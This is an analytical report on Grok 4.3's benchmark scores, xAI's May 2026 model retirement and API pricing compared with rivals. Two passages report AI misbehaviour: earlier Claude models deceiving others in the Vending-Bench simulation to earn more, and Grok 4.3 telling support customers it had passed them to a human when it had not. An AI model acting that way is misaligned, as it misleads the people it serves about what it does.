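Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1 of the Index on June 16. It removed IFBench, replaced τ²-Bench Telecom with τ³-Banking, and brought in harder or revised versions of GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench. It also raised the weight of agent tasks from 25% to 34%.

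Grok 4.3's score on the new version can be worked out from its successors' results. In July, Grok 4.5 scored 54, which was 16 points above Grok 4.3. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 and put it 23 points ahead:

- From Grok 4.5: 54 − 16 = 38
- From Grok 4.6: 61 − 23 = 38

Other models' scores fell too, but most of them fell by less. The table compares the June 7 rankings with the version 4.1 scores.

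| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −12 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.2 | 38 (calculated) | −15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −8 |

Grok 4.3 lost the most, probably because two of its best results, the 98% and the 81%, no longer counted. It went from slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro to six points behind. This also affects the price comparison, because DeepSeek V4 Pro cost only 4 cents per Index task, against 99 cents for GPT-5.5. The day after those figures came out, xAI advertised that Grok 4.3 offered 2 to 10 times more intelligence per dollar than other frontier models, but gave no calculation. The result would depend heavily on whether the comparison included DeepSeek.

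The Index has changed several more times since then. A small update on August 6 improved the grading and raised scores slightly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). That would explain why Grok 4.5, which scored 54 in July, had an implied score of 56 a week after the update. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had scored 53 on version 4.3. A reader who compared that number with Grok 4.3's score from April could easily conclude that the three models were equally good.

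The November version, 5.0.1, has nine tests and no longer includes GDPval-AA. AA-Omniscience has a new set of 3,000 questions, and its results are not comparable with the old ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate Progress Index, which uses a different statistical method. Two scores are best compared when they come from the same index and version. If they don't, the gap between two models on one version is a better guide than either score alone.

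### Scores at lower reasoning effort

The headline results are for Grok 4.3 at high reasoning effort, but the API uses low effort unless the developer changes it. Artificial Analysis also lets reasoning models write as much as their makers allow. A developer who keeps the default setting, or sets a tight limit on output, may not get the same quality.

The difference can be large. Dataconomy's *Grok 4.3 (Non-reasoning)* (2026) lists Artificial Analysis's early May results with reasoning off. The page has formatting errors, including a 658% score on one test, but the figures below are plausible.

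| Test | High effort | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.0 | 53 | 31 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 98% | 65.8% |
| IFBench | 81% | 47.6% |

Grok 4.3 would fail about 2 of the 114 telecom cases at high effort and about 39 with reasoning off. A shop could still sensibly turn reasoning off to save money on questions about opening hours or delivery charges, but doing so would be a poor choice for a support agent that has to diagnose a fault over several steps.

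Results at low and medium effort probably lie between the two columns, but assuming they lie halfway would be risky. A developer could run the same hundred or so real cases at low and high effort, count the failures, and pay for more reasoning only where it prevents enough failures.

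## Reading the Vals AI results and other tests

The company Vals AI tests models on professional work, such as legal research, financial analysis and medical coding. At launch, Grok 4.3 came first on its tests about court cases and loan agreements, but scored only 11% on a test of mathematical proofs. Vals has since dropped the first two tests from its main ranking, and Grok 4.3 ranks 77th of 95 models on its newer legal research test.

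### How Vals tests models

Test questions published online tend to end up in training data, so a model may score well because it has already seen the answers. Vals AI therefore keeps its own test questions private. Its *Methodology* describes three sets for most of these tests: an open set of examples, a larger private set that companies can license for their own checks, and the test set, which Vals never releases. The company also runs some public tests, using the same software and settings for every model.

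In July 2025, an earlier model, Grok 4, set records on public tests of mathematics and science but had middling results on private tests of tax and law, according to Vals AI's *Updates* (2025). The gap was wider on tests with images.

Buyers can't check whether private questions resemble their own work or whether the marking is fair. A lab that licensed the second set could, in principle, tune a model to it, and Vals says that results on that set track results on the test set.

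A strict automatic check grades some answers, and another AI model grades the rest against a list of criteria. Vals publishes the accuracy, cost and time for each test, and a standard error, which shows roughly how far a score might move by chance.

As of November 2026, the Vals Index is a weighted average of tests in four fields, with each field's weight based on its share of the US economy, according to Vals AI's *Vals Index*. Finance makes up 52% of the score, coding 37%, legal work 8% and tax 3%. A model could fail every legal task and lose less than eight points, so the legal tests are more useful to a law firm than the Index.

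### First place on court cases

CaseLaw v2 tests models on questions about recent Canadian court decisions. The model receives the documents and might have to choose the best precedent for a situation, quote the passage that defines a term, or calculate a figure from a table. Vals AI's *CaseLaw* puts Grok 4.3 first with 79.31%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which also marks the answers, scored 73.42%.

The test set has only 104 questions, so the lead is small in absolute terms:

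- Grok 4.3: 104 × 79.31% = 82.5 questions
- GPT-5.1: 104 × 73.42% = 76.4 questions
- Standard error of Grok 4.3's score, if each answer is simply right or wrong: √(0.79 × 0.21 ÷ 103) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

A different set of 104 questions could plausibly have put GPT-5.1 first. Vals averages several runs of each model, which reduces the effect of variation between runs but not the uncertainty from using so few questions.

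The improvement on Grok 4.20, which scored 54.45%, is much too large to be due to chance. Vals tested Grok 4.20 with reasoning too, so the improvement is unlikely to come from the "always-on reasoning" that VentureBeat's launch article suggests suits legal work. Grok 4.3 may be better at sticking to the documents. Vals found that models often picked out only part of the relevant passage and fell back on general knowledge, despite instructions not to.

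#### Does it show general legal ability?

CaseLaw v2 has never tracked general ability closely. When Vals introduced it in August 2025, the leader was GPT-4.1, with 78.1%. GPT-4.1 was already four months old and doesn't reason before answering, yet it beat newer reasoning models, including Grok 4. (Vals has since changed the marking, so that 78.1% is not directly comparable with Grok 4.3's score.)

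Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, its running log of results, shows similar oddities. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on several other tests but 50th on this one. Claude Opus 4.6 made the top ten on every test except CaseLaw.

The newer Legal Research Bench requires the model to research cases and statutes itself and support its answer with citations. Grok 4.3 scored 15.38%, barely above Grok 4.20's 13.94%, while the best model in late November scored 56.3%. Together, the two results suggest that Grok 4.3 is good at answering questions about court decisions it is given, but poor at finding them. Grok 4.3 could still be useful to a firm that already has a reliable search system.

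Vals removed CaseLaw from the Index on May 4, four days after Grok 4.3's release, and no longer runs the test on new models, so later models have had no chance to take first place. Vals described the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer usefully distinguished between models, which is surprising for a test with a top score of 79%.

### First place on loan agreements

CorpFin tests how well a model understands long credit agreements, the contracts behind large corporate loans. Grok 4.3 took first place from GPT-5.5, which had just reached the top with 68.4%. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had recently come sixth with 68.2%. If both scores come from the same set of questions, the leading models scored almost the same, and a bank had little reason to choose one because it ranked first.

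Vals eventually replaced CorpFin for this reason. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) dates the replacement to May, but Vals's change log dates it to August 13. In the new test, AI models build financial models in Excel. Li and colleagues work for the investment firm a16z, which has invested in Vals, so their praise for Vals's independence deserves some skepticism.

### Weak results on proofs and coding

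ProofBench tests whether a model can write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level. For each one, the model gets the theorem in English and in Lean, a programming language for proofs. It can search a library of existing results and test its work, and it has 40 turns to submit a proof. Lean either accepts or rejects the proof, so there is no partial credit.

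Grok 4.3 scored 11% on ProofBench at launch. This was a poor result even then, since GPT-5.4 had scored 56% in March and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 45% in February. Grok 4.3 may have scored low partly because it didn't always finish. Vals AI's *ProofBench* reports that many models use up their turns without submitting anything, and that one model near the bottom of the ranking gets nearly all of its submitted proofs right.

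By October 29, 2026, four systems had scored 100% on a revised version of the test. Grok 4.6 scored 51%, and the newer Grok 4.7 scored only 26%. The new results don't include Grok 4.3, and Vals warns against comparing them with older scores. Few businesses need formal proofs, but those that do have much better options than Grok 4.3.

The coding results matter to more people. According to VentureBeat, Vals found improvement in some areas but still considered the model weak at general coding. On Vibe Code Bench, where a model has to build a complete web application from scratch, Grok 4.3 scored 19.40%, up from 4.06% for Grok 4.20. GPT-5.5 had scored 69.8% in the spring. Vals tightened the grading in November, so the gap with GPT-5.5 is approximate, but it is far too wide for the grading change to explain.

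### Where Grok 4.3 stood in late November

Vals AI's page for Grok 4.3 listed a Vals Index score of 48.28% in late November 2026. The top model at the time, Claude Fable 5.2, had 70.06%, and Grok 4.7 had 56.53%. Grok 4.3 isn't in the current ranking, so its score probably comes from an older version of the Index, and the real gap may be larger.

Changes to the Index have moved these scores a lot. Vals AI's *Grok 4.6* (2026) shows that model with 71.82% in August. Its successor scored 15 points lower in November, after Vals had rebuilt the Index around harder tests. Grok 4.20 scored 57.70% in March, but Vals AI's *Grok 4.20 (Reasoning)* (2026) now shows 47.65%. Grok 4.3's 0.6-point lead over that figure is too small to mean much, even if both scores come from the same version of the Index.

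The individual tests are more informative. The table includes only those that can be identified from Vals's other pages. The match for SWE-bench Verified is probable but less certain than the others.

| Test | Task | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.3's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 88.64% | 91.41% | 22 of 138 |
| LegalBench | Answer legal reasoning questions | 77.74% | 84.46% | 32 of 151 |
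| MMMU Pro | Answer academic questions with images | 83.47% | 83.06% | 34 of 93 |
| TaxEval | Answer tax questions | 74.12% | 70.81% | 89 of 145 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in real software | 72.20% | 71.40% | 57 of 88 |
| MedCode | Assign medical codes to patient records | 32.16% | 38.07% | 74 of 107 |
| MedScribe | Write clinical notes | 63.41% | 74.40% | 82 of 109 |
| Vibe Code Bench | Build a web application | 4.06% | 19.40% | 98 of 129 |
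| Legal Research Bench | Research law and cite sources | 13.94% | 15.38% | 77 of 95 |
| Tax Agent Bench | Research US corporate tax questions | 6.95% | 6.18% | 80 of 86 |

Vals names LegalBench as Grok 4.3's best result, although 22nd of 138 on GPQA Diamond is a higher placing.

Grok 4.3's three best ranks are all on public tests, a pattern Vals also saw with Grok 4. Training on the questions could partly explain this, but so could the type of task. The three tests where it ranks highest have questions with short answers, while the three where it ranks lowest require long tasks using tools. Either way, its LegalBench score is weak evidence of how well it would carry out research.

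#### Cost and time per test

At launch, Grok 4.3 cost an average of $0.38 per test on the Index and took 584 seconds, or nearly ten minutes. The table compares its cost with other figures that Vals published in April.

| Model | Cost per test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.12 |
| GLM-5.1 | $0.22 |
| Grok 4.3 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.80 |

Grok 4.3 cost about half as much per task as the American models but, despite its low price per token, clearly more than the Chinese ones.

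The time is harder to reconcile with Artificial Analysis's finding that Grok 4.3 was unusually fast. The two used different tasks, and Vals measures the whole time an agent takes, including searches and other tool use, whereas Artificial Analysis timed only the model's writing. Still, Vals lists a time of 2 minutes 24 seconds for Grok 4.20, so Grok 4.3 may be much slower than its predecessor on long jobs. Vals ran Grok 4.3 at high reasoning effort, so its times and scores don't apply to the default setting.

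### Running a simulated business

VentureBeat also reported that Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, called Grok 4.3 a "big regression" on its Vending-Bench 2 simulation. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, found large gains on agent tasks.

In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or never, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

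Grok 4.3's main problem was inactivity. Andon Labs said the model had "narcolepsy problems" and would do nothing for several simulated days when it should have been acting. A vending business loses money when this happens, because the fees continue while the machine runs out of stock. VentureBeat did not report the final balance, so its article doesn't show how large the regression was.

The length of the simulation could explain why other tests missed this. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) put a run at about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests on the same slide. A customer-support test also gives the model a new message to answer at every step, while in the simulation the model can wait until the next day without anyone complaining.

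A lower score on Vending-Bench 2 is not always a bad sign. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 also did worse than its predecessors, but behaved better than earlier Claude models, which had deceived others to make more money. Grok 4.3's inactivity was not a similar improvement in behavior.

Anyone who plans to leave Grok 4.3 running for days could guard against this fairly easily. The surrounding software can record when the model last took a useful action, then alert a person or prompt the model again after a set period without one. A short trial would probably not reveal the problem, so the trial needs to last about as long as the real job.

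### Two smaller tests

Adelante's SupportAgentBench report covers 162 customer-support cases. A simulated customer argues with the model for up to eight turns, and another model gives a score from 0 to 100. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate of unnecessary handovers to human staff, at 3.1%. But it sometimes told customers that it was passing their case to a person and never did so. A developer can catch this by checking that the handover has happened before showing the message.

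The other test is narrower. Appwrite Arena's page for Grok 4.3 (2026) reports how well the model knew Appwrite, a platform that developers use for logins, databases and file storage. In May, Grok 4.3 answered 170 of 191 questions correctly but ranked 11th of 12 models. The test cost $2.06, or about 1.2 cents per correct answer.

### Testing Grok 4.3 on one's own work

The published results disagree so much from task to task that a private trial is worth the effort. It can be small and cheap.

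1. **Collect real cases.** About 200 is a reasonable start. They should include the awkward ones in roughly the proportion in which they occur. Cases that the team used to write or adjust the prompt don't belong in the sample, since the model will look better on them than it is.
2. **Decide what counts as correct.** It is best to write this down before seeing any answers. For a contract question, the rule might be that the answer names the right clause and states the right deadline.
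3. **Run every case at low and high effort.** The prompt, tools and output limit should be the ones that the finished program will use. For agent work, three runs of each case will show how consistent the model is.
4. **Mark the answers without knowing which setting produced them.** Software can check dates, amounts and categories. If an AI model marks the rest, a person should mark about 50 of the same answers to see whether the two agree.
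5. **Add up the bill and the correct answers.** The usage record for each request gives the exact charge. Failed and unfinished requests count toward the cost too.

The right number of cases depends on how precise the result needs to be. For a model that gets about 80% right, the usual 95% margin of error is:

| Cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 11 points |
| 100 | ± 8 points |
| 200 | ± 6 points |
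| 400 | ± 4 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. A team that only wants to rule out a bad model can stop at 50.

#### Example: 200 contract questions

Suppose a company tests Grok 4.3 on 200 questions about its contracts. Each prompt has 6,000 tokens, with no caching. Including reasoning, the model writes an average of 800 tokens per question at low effort and 3,000 at high effort. It gets 156 answers right at low effort and 170 at high effort.

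| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Input: 1.2 million tokens × $1.25 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Output: 160,000 or 600,000 tokens × $2.50 per million | $0.40 | $1.50 |
| Total | $1.90 | $3.00 |
| Correct answers | 156 (78%) | 170 (85%) |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.0122 | $0.0176 |

The company should first check that the improvement is real. Because both settings faced the same questions, only the questions on which they differed matter. Suppose high effort fixed 22 wrong answers but spoiled 8 right ones, a net gain of 14. As a rough rule, the net gain should be more than twice the square root of the number of differences:

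2 × √(22 + 8) = 11

Fourteen is more than 11, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Low effort has the lower cost per correct answer, but that figure leaves out the cost of mistakes. If an employee needs five minutes to find and correct each wrong answer, at $30 an hour, every mistake costs $2.50:

- Low effort: $1.90 + (44 × $2.50) = $111.90
- High effort: $3.00 + (30 × $2.50) = $78.00

High effort saves the company about $34 on these 200 questions, even though the bill from xAI is higher. If the employee could fix a mistake for less than about 8 cents ($1.10 ÷ 14), low effort would be cheaper. The company can use the same table to compare Grok 4.3 with another company's model if both get the same cases and are marked the same way. The calculation assumes that somebody notices the mistakes. If nobody checks the answers, the company would have to estimate what a missed deadline or a wrong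 clause could cost, and that figure will usually matter far more than the price of the tokens.

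## Deciding whether a switch saves money

Whether Grok 4.3 saved developers money depended on the model it replaced. Those switching from Grok 4 or Grok 3 paid less than half as much per token, while those switching from Grok 4.1 Fast, xAI's former budget model, paid five to six times as much. Many in the second group didn't choose to switch, because on May 15, 2026, about two weeks after Grok 4.3's launch, xAI withdrew eight older models and sent requests for most of them to the new one.

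### The May 15 retirement

xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* sets out where a request goes if it still uses one of the old names.

| Old model name | Model that now answers | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| grok-4-1-fast-reasoning | Grok 4.3 | Low |
| grok-4-fast-reasoning | Grok 4.3 | Low |
| grok-4-0709 (Grok 4) | Grok 4.3 | Low |
| grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning | Grok 4.3 | None |
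| grok-4-fast-non-reasoning | Grok 4.3 | None |
| grok-3 | Grok 4.3 | None |
| grok-code-fast-1 | Grok Build 0.1 | Not stated |
| grok-imagine-image-pro | Grok Imagine Image Quality | Does not apply |

The old model names still work, so a program that uses one gets a reply instead of an error. But a different model writes the reply, and xAI bills at that model's rates. Grok 4.3 costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

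The notice is inconsistent about the coding model. According to a warning near the top, all the old names redirect to Grok 4.3, but a table further down lists Grok Build 0.1 as the redirect for grok-code-fast-1. Grok Build 0.1 only entered early access on May 19, so coding requests may have gone to Grok 4.3 for the first few days. A developer with an unexpected bill from that week could check which rates xAI applied.

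xAI had first told customers something different. Its email, sent on the night of May 5, warned that requests to the eight models would "no longer work" after the deadline. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the email two days later (Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). According to *LLM providers are retiring models faster than you can migrate*, a post on the programming site DEV, xAI introduced the redirects in a later update to its documentation. The post puts the notice period at nine days.

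A redirect keeps a shop's help desk running when an error would have taken it down, but it is worse than an error for anyone who needs the same model throughout, such as a researcher grading thousands of answers over several months. The researcher might not notice the change of model until it had spoiled the results, whereas an error would have stopped the work at once.

The strongest public complaint came from SpeechMap, a project that studies which subjects AI models are willing to discuss. It had picked Grok 4.1 Fast in March and spent time and money moving to it. The person behind the project objected that xAI had given under two weeks' notice that it was withdrawing a model released only in November, and had offered no cheap, fast replacement. They added, "I will never depend on one of your products again." The redirects came after the complaint, but they wouldn't have resolved it, since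 Grok 4.3 was not a cheap replacement.

The retirement also affected people who had never dealt with xAI. GitHub offered Grok Code Fast 1 in Copilot, its coding assistant, and had to move its withdrawal date up to May 15. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* suggests GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, neither from xAI. Azure customers seem to have had longer. Microsoft's *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning* page was still in its catalogue on June 3, so xAI's retirement date doesn't necessarily apply to a cloud provider's copy of the model.

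### Who paid more and who paid less

The table compares the old rates with those of the replacement model, using October prices for Grok Build 0.1. xAI published the old rates for Grok 4.1 Fast, and Willison's *Grok 4 Fast* gives those for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. The rest come from an April 2026 model list from Sim, a tool for building AI agents.

| Old model | Old input rate | Old output rate | Change in input rate | Change in output rate |
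|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 4 Fast | $0.20 | $0.50 | 6.25 times as much | 5 times as much |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | $0.20 | $1.50 | 5 times as much | 1.3 times as much |
| Grok 4, Grok 3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 58% less | 83% less |

#### Example: one company's monthly bill

Suppose a company sends 100 million input tokens a month and gets back 10 million output tokens, with no caching and no long prompts.

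| Old model | Old bill | New bill |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | $20 + $5 = $25 | $125 + $25 = $150 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | $20 + $15 = $35 | $100 + $20 = $120 |
| Grok 4 | $300 + $150 = $450 | $125 + $25 = $150 |

The Grok 4.1 Fast customer pays six times as much after switching, and the Grok 4 customer pays a third as much. Caching softens the increase slightly, because the price of cached input rises only fourfold, from $0.05 per million tokens on Grok 4.1 Fast to $0.20 on Grok 4.3. Batch processing also helps a little, but even with its 20% discount, Grok 4.3 costs five times Grok 4.1 Fast's standard input rate and four times its standard output rate.

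These figures assume that the new model writes as much as the old one. Grok 4 customers may save more than the table shows, because the redirect puts them on low effort and they probably pay for less reasoning. They may also get worse answers on hard questions. If so, they could spend part of the saving on medium or high effort.

Whether the price increase is worth paying for Grok 4.1 Fast customers depends on their work. A customer who sorts messages into ten categories gains little from a more capable model at six times the price. As SpeechMap pointed out, xAI had no comparable model to offer, but other companies did. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.30 at the time, and MiniMax M2.7 cost $0.30 and $1.20.

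### A migration checklist

Most programs that used the retired model names have been running on Grok 4.3 since May, sometimes without their owners knowing. The steps below are for the owners of these programs and for anyone who has to switch models again when xAI retires Grok 4.3.

1. Search for the old names. They may be in the program's code, in its settings, or in another company's product that calls xAI with the customer's key. The Usage Explorer in xAI's console can filter spending by model.
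2. Replace each name with the intended model and set the reasoning effort explicitly. xAI recommends Grok 4.3 for general work and Grok Build 0.1 for code. Its suggestion for non-reasoning work is no effort, or low effort if the program can wait.
3. Check the longest prompts. Grok 4.1 Fast had a context window of two million tokens, twice the size of Grok 4.3's, so some requests may no longer fit. The higher rates for long prompts also start at a different point, 200,000 tokens instead of 128,000.
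4. Recalculate the bill from a normal week's token counts, with cached input as a separate line.
5. Compare the new answers with saved ones. Nobody can run the retired models on xAI's API any more, so replies saved from before May 15 are the only record of how they behaved there. It is worth saving a few hundred of Grok 4.3's replies now for the same reason.
6. Test anything that depends on the exact form of the reply, such as a program that reads dates or prices from it.
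7. Move a small share of the traffic first and look at the usage records after a day.
8. Keep the model name in one setting and have a second company's model tested and ready. With nine days' notice, there may be no time to start looking for one.

A team that can't do all of this should at least do the second step, which takes a few minutes and keeps the redirect from determining how much reasoning the team pays for.

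### Moving from Grok 4.20 or to a newer Grok

Switching from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.3 would probably raise a customer's bill, because the two models now cost the same per token and Grok 4.3 tends to use more tokens.

Artificial Analysis's bills for the Intelligence Index, $395 for Grok 4.3 and about $494 for Grok 4.20, allow a rough estimate. At today's rates, the Grok 4.20 run would cost:

- If the whole bill were for input: $494 × (1.25 ÷ 2.00) = $309
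- If the whole bill were for output: $494 × (2.50 ÷ 6.00) = $206

The true figure is between the two, so Grok 4.3 would cost at least 28% more than Grok 4.20 on the same tests. It also scored higher on them, especially on office work, which may justify the extra cost. A team that is happy with Grok 4.20's answers has no financial reason to switch.

Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so the company in the example would pay $260 a month instead of $150. Programs that rely on caching face a steeper rise. If 90 million of the company's 100 million input tokens were cached, the bills would be:

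- Grok 4.3: $18.00 + $12.50 + $25.00 = $55.50
- Grok 4.5: $27.00 + $20.00 + $60.00 = $107.00
- Grok 4.6 or 4.7: $45.00 + $20.00 + $60.00 = $125.00

In xAI's October price list, the newer models also have no batch discount. An overnight job therefore costs twice as much for input and three times as much for output as it does on Grok 4.3. But only Grok 4.6 and 4.7 work with the US endpoint, which keeps processing inside the United States for an extra 10%. A customer whose contracts require US processing can't use Grok 4.3 through xAI.

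### How rivals' prices compare

VentureBeat's launch article, *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price*, ranked models by the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens, which put Grok 4.3 in the cheaper half of the market. That ranking suits a program that writes as much as it reads, but most programs read far more than they write. The table shows what the example company's 100 million input and 10 million output tokens would cost at the prices VentureBeat listed.

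| Model, around May 1, 2026 | Input | Output | VentureBeat's sum | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.70 | $25 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.50 | $42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | $3.50 | $80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 | $3.00 | $3.60 | $90 |
| GLM-5 | $1.00 | $3.20 | $4.20 | $132 |
| Grok 4.3 | $1.25 | $2.50 | $3.75 | $150 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $6.00 | $150 |
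| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $3.48 | $5.22 | $209 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | $14.00 | $320 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $17.50 | $400 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $30.00 | $750 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $35.00 | $800 |

Grok 4.3 looks better in VentureBeat's sum than on this bill because its output was unusually cheap relative to its input. In the sum, it cost less than GLM-5 and less than two-thirds as much as Claude Haiku 4.5. For this company, GLM-5 would be cheaper than Grok 4.3, and Haiku would cost the same. Grok 4.3 was much cheaper than the largest American models by either measure. On this bill, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 would each cost roughly five times as much.

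The next table does the same for later prices. The prices for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper version of GPT-5.6, come from 中财网's *SpaceXAI推Grok 4.5 编码AI定价远低于对手* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 come from SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 announcement.

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build 0.1 | October | $1.00 | $2.00 | $120 |
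| Grok 4.3, Grok 4.20 | October | $1.25 | $2.50 | $150 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | $1.00 | $6.00 | $160 |
| Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | October | $2.00 | $6.00 | $260 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | $4.00 | $20.00 | $600 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | $5.00 | $25.00 | $750 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1,500 |

xAI still undercuts its rivals' best models by a wide margin, but Grok 4.3 now competes with their cheaper ones, and there its advantage is small. GPT-5.6 Luna costs only $10 a month more in this example and would be cheaper for a program that writes very little. SpaceXAI's own comparison doesn't include Luna. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since September, so the list needs checking again before a purchase.

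### When the cheaper token price loses

Price per token is a good guide to savings only if the models use similar numbers of tokens and succeed equally often, and they frequently don't. In July, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task on its Intelligence Index, less than the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026). Per token, Kimi's previous version had cost less than a third as much as Grok 4.5 for input and half as much for output.

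Token use on coding tasks can vary widely between models. Grok 4.5 used an average of 1.9 million tokens per task, compared with 6.2 million for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 million for Claude Fable 5. Each model ran in its own maker's coding program, so some of the difference may come from the programs.

#### Example: an agent that reconciles invoices

Suppose a company tries both Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7 for an agent that matches invoices with payments. The prices in this example are real, but the other figures are invented. Each attempt involves many requests, all below 200,000 tokens and without caching.

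| | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per attempt | 400,000 | 240,000 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Input cost | $0.500 | $0.480 |
| Output cost | $0.050 | $0.072 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.550 | $0.552 |
| Attempts that succeed | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per completed task | $0.550 ÷ 0.50 = $1.10 | $0.552 ÷ 0.80 = $0.69 |

Grok 4.3's tokens are much cheaper, but it takes more steps, which cancels out the saving. It also fails more often, so each finished task costs 59% more.

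The extra tokens matter as much as the failures here. If Grok 4.3 had used the same number of tokens as Grok 4.7, an attempt would have cost $0.33 and a completed task $0.66, slightly less than with Grok 4.7. The general rule is that the cheaper model wins if:

its success rate > the other model's success rate × (its cost per attempt ÷ the other model's cost per attempt)

Checking the work usually costs more than the tokens. If an employee on $30 an hour spends two minutes on each attempt, that adds $1 every time, whether or not the attempt succeeded:

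- Grok 4.3: ($0.550 + $1.00) ÷ 0.50 = $3.10 per completed task
- Grok 4.7: ($0.552 + $1.00) ÷ 0.80 = $1.94 per completed task

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate assumes that a failed task has the same chance of succeeding on the next attempt. This is optimistic, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. A fairer comparison also counts the tasks the model never finished and the time someone spent doing them by hand.

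Grok 4.3's lower token price saves money on tasks the model nearly always gets right in one step, such as pulling names out of forms.

### Why the price was so low

xAI has not explained how it set Grok 4.3's price. Three explanations are plausible, and they don't exclude one another.

#### Winning developers back

xAI had fallen behind its rivals by the spring, and VentureBeat read the launch as a bid to be the value choice for businesses. xAI's own marketing supports this. It sold the Bedrock version on intelligence per dollar, and AWS also mentioned keeping high-volume use affordable. The approach outlasted Grok 4.3, too. A July headline had Grok 4.5 "dramatically" undercutting Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*), and xAI advertised Grok 4.7 as half the price of comparable models.

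xAI certainly used its prices to attract customers. The idea that it was trying to win back developers who had left is a guess, and it seems hard to reconcile with the May retirement. A company trying to regain trust probably wouldn't withdraw its cheapest models at nine days' notice.

#### Spare computing capacity

xAI had more computing power than it was using, and here the evidence is much better. On May 6, six days after Grok 4.3's release, Anthropic announced that it would rent the Colossus data center in Memphis. Musk explained that xAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. A June report by 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), from a Chinese business site, gives a less flattering reason: Colossus contained a mixture of chip types that made it hard to train Grok there. It also put the team that trains xAI's base models at fewer than five people in mid-May,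 down from more than 20 a year earlier.

Anthropic's lease later turned out to cover part of Colossus 2 as well. Willison quoted the terms from SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. On June 5, Google also agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment.

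Together, the two leases are worth about $26 billion a year. That is more than the 2025 revenue of all of SpaceX, including rockets and Starlink, which was $18.7 billion according to Tunguz's *SpaceX S1 analysis*. Morales (2026) makes the same comparison in *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX*. The total of more than $70 billion reported in headlines holds only if both contracts run to the end, and Anthropic's 90-day exit makes that far from certain.

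SpaceX's statements confirm that it had spare capacity. *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports Musk's comment that the company didn't need all of it. Glitchwire's *SpaceX's $15 billion Anthropic deal signals a compute market* quotes the S-1 as saying that SpaceX had "sufficient capacity" for both its own models and the leases, and that it expected to sign more leases. Neither statement mentions API prices, so it is plausible but still conjecture that idle chips led the company to accept a low price for using them.

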